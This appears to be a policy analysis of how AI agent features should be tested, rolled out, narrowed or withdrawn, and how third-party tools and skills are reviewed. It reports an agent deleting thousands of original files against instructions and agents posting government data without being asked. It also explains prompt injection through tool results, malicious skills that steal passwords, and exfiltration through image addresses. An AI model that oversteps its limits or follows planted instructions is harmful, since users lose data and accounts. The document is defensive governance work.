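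Google gave low-risk launches an almost trivial checklist. A launch could qualify if it needed no new server programs and added less than 10% extra traffic. Those criteria would be dangerous for agents, because giving an email agent permission to send might need no new server program and add hardly any traffic, and a rewritten prompt might add none. A fast path for agents should depend on what the change lets the agent do and whether users can reverse it.

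Google's engineers also built kill switches into risky launches. On a Christmas site that tracked Santa's journey, they called these "Make-children-cry switches". Many Google products use feature flags, which typically expose a change to 1% to 10% of users at first and let engineers reverse it immediately without affecting other changes.

An off switch is of little use if nobody has tested it. *Introduction of Prod Readiness Review in KEPs* (Belamaric, 2020) lists the aims of the Kubernetes review, which include letting operators turn off an unfinished feature without major consequence and return to an older version without losing data. The review questions in *production readiness* ask which measurements should prompt a rollback and whether the developers have tested upgrading, downgrading and upgrading again.

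A test of an agent's off switch has to include work in progress. Switching off an email agent should stop new sessions, scheduled tasks and messages waiting to go out, and it should cut off the agent's access to the user's accounts. If the agent has moved five of ten meetings when the switch takes effect, the user needs to know which five. Kubernetes eventually locks most features on, so operators can no longer turn them off. An agent's developer should keep the off switch permanently, because someone may find a new attack years after release.

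### Where the assumptions fail

Ordinary software gives the same output for the same input, so a test that sometimes fails usually points to a defect in the program or the test. Kubernetes requires at least two weeks of consistent results from the main tests before general availability. An agent can take different steps each time, and Huo and colleagues point out that several different answers may be equally acceptable. An agent that handles a case correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of passing 100 runs in a row, so a rule that requires every run to pass would usually reject it. Letting the developer rerun a failed test doesn't solve this, because an agent that is right half the time has a 97% chance of passing at least once in five tries. The criterion for promotion therefore has to be a success rate, measured over enough runs to estimate it.

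Attackers cause a different problem because they respond to the release. Google's model assumes that damage grows in proportion to the traffic exposed, which is reasonable for a bug. But a malicious web page aimed at a new agent would succeed a hundred times as often at full release as during a 1% rollout, so attackers have more reason to create one at full release. Like a small beta, a week without incidents at 1% is therefore weak evidence about attacks.

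Rollback is the most serious difference. Restoring last week's version of an email agent doesn't unsend its emails, and an agent can do a lot of damage before anyone reacts. In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted about 48,000 working files. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* puts the time at 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. The first ten recovery tasks went well, but in the eleventh the agent was clearing out a test environment in which 614 folders were pointers to the originals, and it followed them and deleted the original files. It also destroyed the saved copies in Git, the version control system that might have restored the files. This is one person's account, and the post has since disappeared, but the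 point about speed holds even if some details are wrong. No rollout dashboard would have reacted in under two minutes, and an older version of Claude Code could not have brought the files back.

Lonkar rightly concludes that teams should identify irreversible actions before release and put stricter controls on them. For an agent that can change records or start outside processes, he suggests requiring approval during the canary stage or running the agent in shadow mode. Google has a similar technique called teeing, in which the new version receives a copy of live traffic and engineers discard its responses. An email agent in shadow mode could record the messages it would have sent, but it would never see what would have happened next. If its first message would have brought an angry reply, the rest of the simulated session would not show how the agent would have handled it.

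Harm can also surface after the stage has ended. If the agent books a hotel for the wrong weekend, the user may not find out until check-in. Suppose half of all serious incidents take more than a week to be reported. The canary in the earlier example would cause 20 in its week, but only 10 would be reported by the end of it. The old version would also have 10 reports per million sessions, because late reports from previous weeks keep arriving, so the new version would look no worse even though it causes twice as many incidents. To avoid this, the developer should count incidents by the date of the session and give both versions the same time for reports to arrive. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes, and for an agent that has to include the time its mistakes take to show.

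### Release gates designed for agents

Several researchers have proposed release rules that account for some of these differences. To handle varying outputs, Bhardwaj's release gate deploys a new version if AgentAssay's verdict is pass, blocks it if fail, and sends it for manual review if inconclusive. The developer sets the risk thresholds. Allowing an inconclusive result improves on ordinary tests, which would force a small sample into a pass or a fail.

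Bhardwaj tested the framework with five models in three scenarios (online shopping, customer support and code generation). The 7,605 trials cost $227, or about three cents each. He estimates that one complex run on a frontier model costs $5 to $15, so the test agents were probably doing much simpler work than a commercial agent would. At $5 to $15 a run, one check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. To save money, he compares how the agent worked, such as which tools it used, as well as whether it succeeded. In his experiments, this method detected 86% of changes in behavior, while pass-or-fail results detected none. However, an agent that works differently isn't necessarily working worse, so a person would still have to judge many of the detected changes.

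Maiorano proposes using thresholds to decide whether to promote a new version of a chat agent, hold it or roll it back. The thresholds include a task success rate of at least about 80% and a safety pass rate of at least 95%. He developed the scheme on one commercial system over about three months, with 257 evaluation runs and more than 20 internal releases. During two weeks of fixes guided by simulated users, the share of simulated conversations that passed rose from about 57% to 70%. Scores on single answers did not predict whether users would reach their goals, so a release decision needs more than one kind of test.

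Maiorano set the success-rate limit well below the usual 92% to 95% so that normal variation wouldn't block a release. That makes the limit suitable for catching a sharp decline, but he didn't intend it to show what level of harm is acceptable. A 95% safety pass rate allows one response in twenty to fail, which might be tolerable for clumsy answers in a chat window but not for an agent that sends contracts.

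Lonkar's proposal comes closest to a full release process for agents. Under it, the developer sets the canary criteria before deployment, names someone with authority to stop the rollout, and keeps the agent unchanged during the canary stage. Besides limiting the share of users, the developer can restrict the agent's tools, data access and number of tool calls. The developer also assigns each change a risk tier before seeing any results, which removes the temptation to call a change minor after it fails a strict test.

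Lonkar's simulation ran 3,000 campaigns of ten proposed updates under each of several conditions. When the automated grader was much too generous, a gate that relied on it accepted a harmful update in 2,997 campaigns. A gate that first checked the grader against a more reliable procedure accepted none. But with 5,000 test cases and 5,000 grader checks for each measure, the stricter gate's power to accept good updates was only 53% to 76%. The simulation illustrates the risk of letting one AI model grade another unchecked. It didn't test the canary stage, so nobody yet knows how well criteria fixed in advance would work on a live agent.

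### Which changes should reopen the decision

An approval covers a particular combination of model, tools, instructions and safeguards. In Bhardwaj's invented example, an agent sends 93% of support tickets to the right team on Monday. The company that supplies the model then updates it without notice, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%. The agent's developer ran no tests because it had changed nothing itself. A developer that buys its model from another company should keep the model version fixed where it can, and otherwise run a small set of tests every day.

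A full repeat of the original evaluation after every change would be too expensive. A sensible minimum depends on what changed:

| Change | What could go wrong | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model | Almost any behavior can shift | Ordinary tasks, attacks and a staged rollout |
| New tool | New kinds of harm, and new content that can carry an attack | Attacks through the new tool, and a separate count of incidents involving it |
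| Altered prompt | The agent may read its limits differently | Ordinary tasks, vague requests and a sample of attacks |
| Altered safeguard | Dangerous actions may get through, or safe ones may not | Known dangerous actions, fresh attacks and false alarms |

Lonkar puts some wording changes in his lowest tier, which is reasonable for the style of a summary but too lenient for an agent's standing instructions. Such instructions were among the safeguards that halved attack success in Anthropic's browser pilot. An agent with long-term memory can also change without any release, because what it stored last month affects what it does today. Scheduled retesting would catch some of this drift. When an agent uses tools run by other companies, those companies can also alter the tools after review.

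### Narrowing or withdrawing a released feature

Restricting a faulty feature is usually a better first response than withdrawing it. If the email agent starts misdirecting messages, the developer can remove its permission to send but still let it save drafts. This stops the incidents, and most users keep most of the benefit. The developer could also return to manual approval, but that is a weak safeguard if people approve the prompts without reading them.

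Before launch, the developer should write down which signals will trigger each response. After one confirmed case of irreversible harm, the developer should suspend the permission involved while someone reads the full session record. If an attack succeeds outside testing, the developer should close the route it used within hours, without waiting to measure how often it succeeds, because the same text may work on every user. If minor incidents rise above their limit, restoring the previous version is usually enough. Withdrawing the feature completely makes sense when the developer can't identify the cause, or when the cause is something the feature can't work without.

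Runtime monitoring supplies most of these signals. Huo and colleagues recommend automatic alerts for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps, regular reading of sampled sessions, and user failure reports linked to the record of what the agent did. Qi and colleagues include versioned session records among an agent's basic components. Without version information, a developer with 30 reports of deleted mail can't tell whether the deletions all began with Tuesday's prompt change. Monitoring after the fact still comes too late for the 103-second deletion, so actions like that one need a check that runs before the tool call and can block it.

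Public examples of a developer pausing a released agentic feature are hard to find. The closest comparison from ordinary software is Microsoft's pause of the Windows 10 update. The pause protected people who had not yet installed the update but did not help those who had already lost their files.

OpenAI has paused the training of models, an earlier step than withdrawing a product. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause came in September, hours after the company disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer. In one, agents searching a Department of Education site found developer keys for accessing government data, though they gathered only public information. In another, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online without being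 asked.

OpenAI said that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it has since resumed. It was right to stop, but outsiders cannot check how confident a developer is. A developer that suspends part of an agentic feature should publish the conditions for its return, such as a fix for the cause, a repeat of the tests that missed it and a new staged rollout starting at 1%. Otherwise the developer will rush the second release under the same pressure as the first.

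## What does app store review show about approving third-party tools?

Agents often use tools that somebody else built, such as the apps that OpenAI's Dots connects to. A malicious app could steal a user's files even if OpenAI's own software worked perfectly, so someone has to decide which outside tools an agent may use. App stores have made similar decisions for years on a much larger scale.

### What Apple checks

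Apple reviews every app and every update before it reaches the App Store. As Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026) explains, software looks for malicious patterns, near-copies of other apps and suspicious changes in updates, which lets human reviewers concentrate on the submissions that most need their attention. In 2025, Apple reviewed 9,100,620 submissions and rejected 2,093,244 of them, or 23%. Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* sorts the rejections by the section of the guidelines that each submission broke:

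| Section of the guidelines | Rejections | Share of rejected submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 1,354,418 | 65% |
| Legal | 495,673 | 24% |
| Design | 415,532 | 20% |
| Business | 283,820 | 14% |
| Safety | 151,159 | 7% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one submission can break several rules. The performance section covers problems such as crashes, unfinished features and inaccurate descriptions, so most rejections are at least partly about quality. Some of the smaller categories matter more for agents. Apple rejected over 443,000 submissions for privacy violations and over 22,000 for hidden or undocumented features. The second group most closely resembles tools that secretly do more than their descriptions say.

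The two million rejections are also not a count of bad apps, because developers can submit the same app repeatedly. Apple approved 387,087 submissions after first rejecting them. An app rejected for a crash adds to the total even if it was never dangerous and the developer later fixes it.

### The number a rejection rate leaves out

Users meet only the apps that reviewers approve, so the figure that matters most to them is the number of harmful apps that reviewers missed. A rejection rate can't supply it. Suppose two stores each review 1,000 submissions and reject 230:

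| | Store A | Store B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions rejected | 230 | 230 |
| Harmful apps submitted | 20 | 100 |
| Harmful apps caught | 18 | 50 |
| Harmful apps missed | 2 | 50 |

Both stores reject apps at the same rate as Apple, but Store B exposes its users to 25 times as many harmful apps as Store A. Store B could also report blocking nearly three times as many harmful apps.

Apple's transparency report doesn't include an estimate of how many harmful apps pass review. In 2025, Apple removed nearly 59,000 apps that had passed review as ordinary games or utilities and then changed to commit financial fraud. That is equivalent to about 2.7% of the 2.17 million apps on the store, and it includes only the cases Apple found. A store could estimate how many it missed by closely examining a random sample of approved apps, or by submitting harmful test apps from ordinary-looking accounts and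 counting how many are approved.

Researchers have come closer to measuring how many bad submissions go undetected in the newer markets for agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a new task. ClawHub is the main market for skills that work with OpenClaw, an open-source agent. *After the Party* (2026) compared security scanners with a reference standard and found that the scanners caught between 21.67% and 61.06% of the bad skills.

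The share of skills that a scanner flags is much less informative. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that one scanner flagged up to 41.93% of skills on ClawHub and another flagged 16.74%. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc and Paz (2026) examined 67,453 skills with three scanners, one of them made by Paz's employer, Nvidia. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner, and all three flagged just 0.69% of the whole collection. ClawHub's own final verdict was "malicious" for 206 skills, or 0.3%. A market that banned every skill flagged by any scanner would therefore lose many harmless ones and could still let harmful ones through.

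### Malicious skills in 2026

Early in 2026, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only a file of instructions and an account more than a week old. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by February 5, security researchers had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. The skills stole saved passwords, private keys and cryptocurrency wallet data. The attackers gave them names similar to those of popular skills and inflated their download counts and ratings, so users who treated popularity as evidence of safety were more likely to pick a malicious one.

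Markets with security checks let malicious skills through too. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and confirmed 400 malicious skills. Of these, 262 were previously undisclosed and were in three registries that claimed to check for malicious skills. One of the three, ClawHub, was by then using both its own moderation system and VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware.

Other searches produced very different totals. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 highly malicious skills, mostly by searching a historical copy of ClawHub. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) scanned 134,934 skills from three markets and found 82 with hidden malicious behavior among the flagged skills that people reviewed. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 in an April 2026 copy of ClawHub, just under 1% of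 its 66,157 skills. All these totals are minimums because they depend on what the detector flagged and how many flagged skills people had time to read.

ClawHub seems to have improved its cleanup. *From Instructions to Exploits* checked again in July and found only 23 of the 627 skills still identifiable in the registry, all with a warning label. But a skill that steals passwords needs to run only once, so removing it months later does little for people who have already installed it.

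### Rules that tie evidence to reach or access

Some platforms require more evidence before an app can reach more people or more sensitive data:

| Platform | Requirement | What the developer gets |
|---|---|---|
| Google Play, new personal accounts | 12 testers for 14 days in a row | Permission to apply for public release |
| Apple's TestFlight | Apple's approval of the first test version | Up to 10,000 outside testers |
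| Google account data | Verification by Google | More than 100 users |
| Restricted Google account data handled on a server | Independent security assessment every year | Continued access to the data |
| Google Play, after release | A crash rate below 1.09% overall and 8% on each phone model | Full visibility in the store |

The Google Play testing rule applies to personal developer accounts created after November 13, 2023. A test with 12 people proves very little by itself, because even if none of them has a problem, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would have one is about 22%. Developers can also easily find 12 people who have no real interest in the app. Testers Community's *Google Play Prism* offers to help developers find 20 testers for free.

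Google's *App testing requirements for new personal developer accounts* also lists questions that developers must answer after the test, and these are more useful. Developers must report whether testers used every feature, whether they used the app as the public probably will, and how their use differed. They must also describe what they changed as a result and how they decided the app was ready. An agent's developer should have to answer the same questions about beta volunteers and support the answers with session counts.

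Apple caps the number of beta testers but sets no minimum. Apple's *Beta testing made simple with TestFlight* says a developer can invite up to 100 members of its own team, and up to 10,000 outsiders once Apple has approved the first version. Apple blocked more than 2.5 million TestFlight submissions in 2025 over fraud or security concerns. Apple's rules still require review for apps labeled as betas, and the 10,000-person cap limits how many people a missed fault can harm.

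Google's crash limits are unusual because they are public numbers that keep applying after release. According to *Android vitals*, Google uses the last 28 days of data and may show an app to fewer people or put a warning on its store page if the app exceeds a limit. Google also sets a separate limit for each phone model, so a good average can't hide a model on which the app constantly fails. It states that it calculates crash rates by daily user. If someone plays a game three times in a day and it crashes once, the crash rate for that user is 100%, while a count by session would give 33%.

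An agent directory could copy this arrangement, with limits for each kind of action and each severity band. Collecting the data would be the hard part, because a phone can detect a crash but not a misdirected email.

Google's rules for account data are the closest to what agents need. To read someone's Gmail, an outside app must request a scope, which specifies the data and what the app may do with it. According to Google's help pages, an unverified app that requests sensitive scopes can have at most 100 users. The cap applies over the project's whole lifetime, and Google won't reset it and lifts it only after verification. If a verified app starts using new sensitive scopes before Google approves them, the cap and a warning screen apply again, so a developer can't build an audience with harmless permissions and then quietly add dangerous ones.

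Restricted scopes, which give wide access to a user's data, have stricter requirements. According to Google's *Restricted scope verification*, an app that handles such data on a server must pass a security assessment by an independent company from Google's approved list. It must repeat the assessment at least every 12 months, and may need another if it adds a restricted scope. The assessors check that the developer stores data securely and can delete it on request. Like the security certifications that business platforms publish, the assessment doesn't cover whether the app acts sensibly.

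### How OpenAI reviews tools for ChatGPT

Many integrations use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets an agent find and call tools on a server, usually one run by the tool's developer. OpenAI began accepting outside apps for review on December 17, 2025 (*Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT*, 2025). It now reviews plugins, which can combine an MCP server with skills, for a directory that ChatGPT and Codex share.

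Developers must verify their identity or their company's before they submit anything. They must also label every tool in three ways. A read-only tool only retrieves information. A destructive tool can do something irreversible, which includes sending a message. An open-world tool reaches the public internet or people outside a private account or workspace. Applied to an email agent's tools, the definitions in OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* give these labels:

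| Tool | Read-only | Destructive | Open-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox | Yes | No | No |
| Save a draft | No | No | No |
| Permanently delete a message | No | Yes | No |
| Email a client | No | Yes | Yes |

The developer must justify each label in writing, but a good justification doesn't make up for a wrong label. If a tool that only reads data is labeled as one that writes, the developer must correct the label on the server and have OpenAI scan it again. OpenAI's *Plugins* lists incorrect or missing labels as a common cause of rejection. In *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer, Hyunje_kim, describes waiting months for a decision and then receiving a rejection of this kind, probably because a tool that created a new session on the company's server was labeled read-only. That mistake was probably harmless, but the same check would apply to a tool labeled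 read-only that deletes files.

OpenAI's reviewers can also try the plugin. OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* asks for a video, a test account with sample data, five cases in which the plugin should work, and three in which it should decline to act. In its example, a plugin for searching notes should refuse a request to transfer $100.

These eight cases are reasonable evidence that an honest developer's plugin works. They are much weaker evidence about harm, because none has to involve an attack, and the developer writes them all and runs the five positive ones before submitting, so they aren't a held-out test. A dishonest developer also knows which account the reviewers will use and could program the server to behave well only for that account.

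### How Anthropic's rules differ

Anthropic uses similar labels in its connector directory. According to its checklist for developers, Claude can run read-only tools without asking each time, but always asks the user before running destructive ones. A false read-only label would therefore remove a safeguard. To make the labels meaningful, Anthropic rejects any tool that can both read and write, such as one that can send any request to a service, and requires the developer to split it.

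The two companies also define "destructive" differently. Anthropic applies the label to tools that modify or delete data, while OpenAI applies it only to irreversible outcomes. A tool that moves a message to another folder would probably be destructive in Anthropic's directory but not in OpenAI's. Anthropic's definition produces more prompts, which may make people less attentive to the important ones, while OpenAI's requires someone to judge correctly what a user can undo.

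Anthropic checks the wording of tool descriptions as well, because the model reads them. It rejects descriptions that contain hidden instructions, promote a product or tell Claude to use other tools that the user didn't ask for. Anthropic's directory policy also requires a test account and at least three working examples. The policy bans tools that transfer money, and OpenAI bans plugins that do so. These bans are a sensible way to deal with severe harms that a short review can't rule out.

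By default, Anthropic labels a new connector "Community" and lists it after an automated scan. It may then choose connectors that seem highly useful for a deeper review, in which people test every tool, and label those "Verified". Anthropic tells users that verification "isn't a security audit". Once a user connects a Community connector, its tools have the same capabilities and access as any other connector's.

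The deeper review therefore depends on how useful a connector seems, not on how much damage it could do. An obscure connector that can delete a company's files could reach users after only a scan, while a person reviews a popular one that looks up train times. Google's rules for account data are better because the amount of review depends on the access requested. Anthropic could keep its quick listing for read-only connectors and require human testing before listing any connector that can send or delete data.

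### Extensions that turned harmful after approval

A browser extension can become malicious after a store has approved it. A group that researchers call ShadyPanda published extensions for Chrome and Microsoft Edge, ran some of them honestly for years, and then used updates to turn them into spyware. Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users* reports that five of the extensions, with 300,000 users, worked normally from 2018 until a mid-2024 update made them download new code every hour and run it in the user's browser. Some had "Featured" and "Verified" badges from Google, according to eSecurity Planet's *4.3M Users Exposed in ShadyPanda's Long-Running Browser Hack*. Five other extensions spied on about 4 million Edge users.

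A long clean record was part of the attack. The usual reasoning about incident-free use assumes that a product's behavior doesn't depend on how much people trust it. If the developer is dishonest, six years without an incident may only show that they were waiting for a larger audience.

An honest developer's tool can also become malicious under a new owner. The Hacker News (2026) describes this happening to two Chrome extensions from the same developer, ShotBird and QuickLens. ShotBird had received a "Featured" flag in January 2025, about a year before the transfer. The developer had put QuickLens up for sale two days after publishing it.

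Two discoveries in the second half of 2026 involved many more people. ModHeader, an extension with over 1.6 million downloads, contained code to collect the addresses of sites users visited and send them to a server each day. *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (SC Media, 2026) reports that this function was off by default, which would have made it hard to detect by watching the extension run. Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader from their stores in July, but people who had already installed it still had to delete it themselves. In October, *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on a group of extensions with 13.4 million installs that redirected searches through servers their operators controlled.

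These totals don't give a failure rate for extension review because they leave out how many extensions the stores approved, but they show that a single mistake in review can affect millions of people.

### Why one review is weak for a remote tool

A store receives the code of an ordinary extension and can inspect each update. But a remote tool's important code runs on the developer's server, where the platform can't see it. Malwarebytes' *How to find and remove credential-stealing Chrome extensions* (2026) describes 30 extensions that stole login details from more than 260,000 users by displaying a page from a remote site over the page the user was viewing. The Chrome Web Store's review didn't include that page because it wasn't part of the extension. Every remote MCP server similarly runs code outside the platform's view, even when its developer is honest.

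OpenAI has tried to solve part of this problem with continuous review. It stores each tool's approved description, input format and labels, and scans the server daily for changes. A new tool stays unavailable until it passes automated checks. If a developer changes an existing tool's description, users keep the old one until the new one passes. OpenAI used to require a new submission and review even for a small change to a description, as jbrodriguez learned after asking in *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin* why one hadn't appeared. The new process gets corrections to users faster, but changes that once needed a new review can now go live after automated checks alone.

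The scans compare only what the server advertises. Suppose an approved connector has a tool for sending email, and its developer changes the server to also copy every message to an outside address. The tool's name, description, input format and labels stay the same, so the daily scan has nothing to flag. OpenAI states that it keeps the definition of a tool, "not a copy of your server implementation", and that server changes take effect before a scan can discover them. The server could also start adding hidden instructions to its results, making an approved tool a source of prompt injection.

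OpenAI requires a new plugin if the server moves to a different web address. That would catch some changes of ownership, but a buyer who acquired the address along with the connector could keep using it.

A platform can catch some changes made after approval by calling tools itself at unpredictable times, from accounts that look like ordinary users', and comparing the results with what it approved. This would reveal hidden instructions in the results, but not whether a tool had secretly copied an email. For the most sensitive tools, the platform could require developers to run their code on its own servers, where it could inspect every change. It should also send each tool as little data as possible to limit what the tool's server could leak.

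Calls to remote tools pass through the agent's harness, so a platform that discovers a malicious connector should be able to block it for every user at once. Extension stores couldn't do as much for people who had already installed ModHeader.

### Who reviews the platform's own features

OpenAI and Anthropic review other companies' tools, but no store reviews features such as Dots or auto mode before their developers promote them. A feature in a phone app or browser extension must still follow the rules of the store that distributes it, although the developer can often switch on new abilities from its own servers. The companies also allow themselves things they forbid to others. For example, Anthropic bans connectors that carry out financial transactions, but Claude in Chrome can open a user's bank site if the user agrees.

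It is reasonable to trust a company's own feature more than a stranger's connector, because the company can inspect all the code, control every update and test the feature with its safeguards in place, and it has little motive to steal its customers' passwords. But reviewers look for other problems besides hidden malice. Apple rejects far more submissions for poor performance than for safety violations, and an agent's developer can also make honest mistakes. The developer also has a launch date to meet, which is a reason to have someone else check its evidence.

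Outside researchers, not the stores, found many of the malicious extensions and skills described above, partly because anyone can download and inspect the files. Outsiders can examine much less of an agent that runs on its developer's servers, so a reviewer would need access that only the developer can grant. With that access, an outside reviewer could read a random sample of sessions, run attacks the developer has never seen, and confirm that users will get the version that was tested, including after later changes.

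Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have voluntarily agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026). The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies may have to hire auditors a month before those standards are set.

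An auditor who checks only internal controls could confirm that a company held every required meeting before releasing its email agent, without learning how often the agent misdirects mail. To help with a promotion decision, the auditor would have to test the feature and see the incident records from its beta.

The auditor's independence also matters. Google chooses which assessors may examine apps that use restricted data, and it can cut off an app that doesn't pass. An audit is much weaker evidence if the AI company chooses and pays the auditor and can ignore the findings. The company could partly make up for this by agreeing in advance to publish the main findings, including unfavorable ones, and to delay promotion until it has fixed any severe faults.

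## Should each permission need its own evidence?

An auditor who approves an email agent as a whole approves everything it can do, from searching a mailbox to deleting everything in it. The developer could instead seek approval for one permission at a time. For example, every subscriber might get an agent that reads mail and writes drafts, while only a few thousand testers get one that can also send. Users would get the safer abilities months earlier, and if sending proved faulty, they would lose that permission instead of the whole product.

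Permissions have to be narrower than logins. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) explains that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there. An agent that signs in to a mailbox as the user can usually do whatever the user can, so the harness or the mail service has to separate permission to read from permission to send.

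### Reversibility, reach and exposure

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists about ten factors that make an agent riskier. The most useful for setting the evidence a permission needs are whether the action is reversible, how far its effects reach, and how much untrusted content the agent reads.

IMDA's example of a reversible action is scheduling a meeting, because the agent can reschedule it. An email to an outsider is harder to reverse, and so is anything that creates an obligation, such as a sale. But reversibility is easy to misjudge. In one of IMDA's case studies, the software company Dayos lets its IT support agent handle password resets and access requests without an engineer because it considers these actions fully reversible. An engineer can revoke access in seconds, but by then the wrong person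 may have read the payroll. The agent asks the requester to confirm, but an impostor would confirm too. A better test is how much harm remains after someone undoes the action.

Reach is the number of people or items that one action can affect. Archiving a message affects one item, while creating a filter that archives everything from a client affects messages for months. According to IMDA, access to outside systems makes an incident more severe, because the agent can leak data to those systems or disrupt them, and more likely, because those systems can contain planted instructions.

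If an action is easy to reverse, the developer can learn from mistakes in real use, and most of the evidence for promotion can come from a field record. If nobody can reverse it, each of those mistakes harms a user, so more of the evidence has to come from tests. The wider the action's reach, the lower the incident rate a developer should accept. If the feature is exposed to untrusted content, it should also be tested by adaptive attackers.

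### The email agent's ladder

Most risky permissions have a harmless version that works as a rehearsal. A draft shows whom the agent would have written to, a full shopping basket shows what it would have bought, and the trash folder shows what it would have destroyed. For the email agent, the steps could look like this:

| Permission | Test before release | Field record to collect first | Safeguard |
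|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Planted instructions in messages, attachments and invitations | Staff compare summaries of their own mail with the originals | No web access, and no remote images in its answers |
| Drafting | Vague requests, and contacts who share a name | Errors and omissions in the summaries users receive | Only the user can send |
| Reversible changes | Bulk requests such as "tidy my inbox" | Suggested changes that users reject | An undo log and a limit on items per request |
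| Sending outside | Adaptive attackers trying to get private mail out | Drafts whose recipient the user corrects | Known contacts only at first, with a delay before each message leaves |
| Spending | Fake shops, altered prices and duplicate orders | Baskets that users change or abandon | A daily cap enforced by the payment service |
| Permanent deletion | Shared folders, and shortcuts that point to original files | Messages that users restore from the trash | A backup the agent cannot reach |

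Read access needs a safeguard even though it changes nothing in the mailbox, because an attacker can use it to extract text through an agent that has no permission to send messages. If the agent's answer can include an image from an outside website, an attacker can have the agent put stolen text in the image's address. The user's device then sends that text to the attacker when it loads the image.

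Drafts are good evidence about sending because users correct them. A developer who wants to be fairly sure that fewer than one email in 1,000 will go to the wrong person needs, by the rule of three, 3,000 drafts in a row with the right recipient. The agent in the earlier example, which misdirected eight of its 4,000 emails, would almost certainly have failed this test before it was allowed to send. But a user who overlooks a wrong address will send the email without correcting it, so the developer should also check a sample of the drafts that users sent unchanged.

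Permission to spend money may need less evidence than permission to send email, even though spending sounds more dangerous. With a cap of $50 a day, a user can lose no more than that daily, however badly the agent behaves. Nobody can cap the harm from an email to a competitor in the same way. The order of the steps therefore depends on the limits that come with each permission.

Suppose an email agent moves 30,000 messages to the trash and users restore 12. If the agent had deleted them permanently, users would have lost at least 12 messages they wanted, or one in every 2,500. The developer might also conclude that an email agent never needs permission to delete permanently, since most mail services empty the trash automatically after a few weeks.

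### Four proposals for matching evidence to access

Several published schemes grade agents by what they can do, but none gives a developer a measured failure rate to meet before granting a permission.

| Scheme | What it grades | Does it give numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| Validated deployment principle | Autonomy, sensitivity of the setting, scope of capabilities | No |
| CAGE-1 | Twelve kinds of control, plus overall readiness | Yes, scores from 0 to 4 for how mature the controls are |
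| AWS scoping matrix | The agent's freedom to act and to decide | Only the scope numbers, 1 to 4 |
| IMDA framework | Factors that affect the likelihood and impact of harm | No thresholds |

The report on agentic risk that accompanies the Singapore Consensus includes a principle called validated deployment. Under it, the criteria for releasing, updating or withdrawing an agent depend on how independently the agent acts, how sensitive its setting is and what it can do. Developers build the tests, the organisations that deploy the agent decide how much autonomy to grant and when to expand or restrict it, and third parties check the results in realistic environments. The principle also calls for reassessing approval while the agent operates. It does not specify how good the results have to be, so two developers could follow it and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

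*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for businesses, with five readiness levels that resemble the ladder. A Level 0 agent stays in a sandbox, Level 1 retrieves and summarises, Level 2 prepares actions for a person to approve, Level 3 takes limited actions by itself, and Level 4 runs whole approved workflows under continuous monitoring. Separately, an assessor scores 12 dimensions, such as tool safety and behavior after a failure. A control scores 1 if it depends on people, 2 if it is documented, 3 if software enforces it as the agent runs, and 4 if the organisation can also monitor it and replay its decisions. Sure wants at least a 3 on every high-risk dimension before an agent goes into production.

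One of Sure's invented cases makes a good test. An agent receives a request to pay a supplier $75,000 under a policy that requires extra approval above $50,000. It has to prepare the payment, hold it and record why. When the assessor adds the approval and repeats the request, the payment should go through. But the CAGE-1 scores measure whether a control exists and runs, and a control can run on every action and still miss most of the dangerous ones. In the test by Ji and colleagues, the spring version of auto mode enforced its checks automatically but let through 70% of the unsafe actions it checked.

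*The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes a calendar agent at four scopes. In Scope 1, the agent finds free times and the user books the meeting. In Scope 2, it sends the invitation once the user approves. In Scope 3, it books the best slot without asking for approval. In Scope 4, it reads in a meeting summary that six people agreed to meet on Friday and books the session without being asked. AWS advises starting at Scope 1 or 2 and advancing as confidence and security mature, but doesn't explain how to measure either. It also recommends automatically reducing an agent's autonomy after a security event.

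AWS's scopes are too coarse for decisions about single permissions. An agent belongs in Scope 3 or higher if it can change anything without a person approving that specific change, so an agent that saves drafts unprompted would share a scope with one that wires money.

IMDA's framework has the most practical detail. It calls for human approval before irreversible actions such as payments, permanent deletions and outgoing messages, and for rollouts that widen by user, by tool and by connected system. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, rolled out coding agents in this gradual way. In October 2025 it released two agents to its own staff only, for low-risk systems and without MCP connections to outside tools. During that phase, it built central logging and tested its controls by attacking them. In the second phase, it is extending the agents to other agencies and then to contractors,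 and is separately opening connections to approved tools, starting with the design program Figma.

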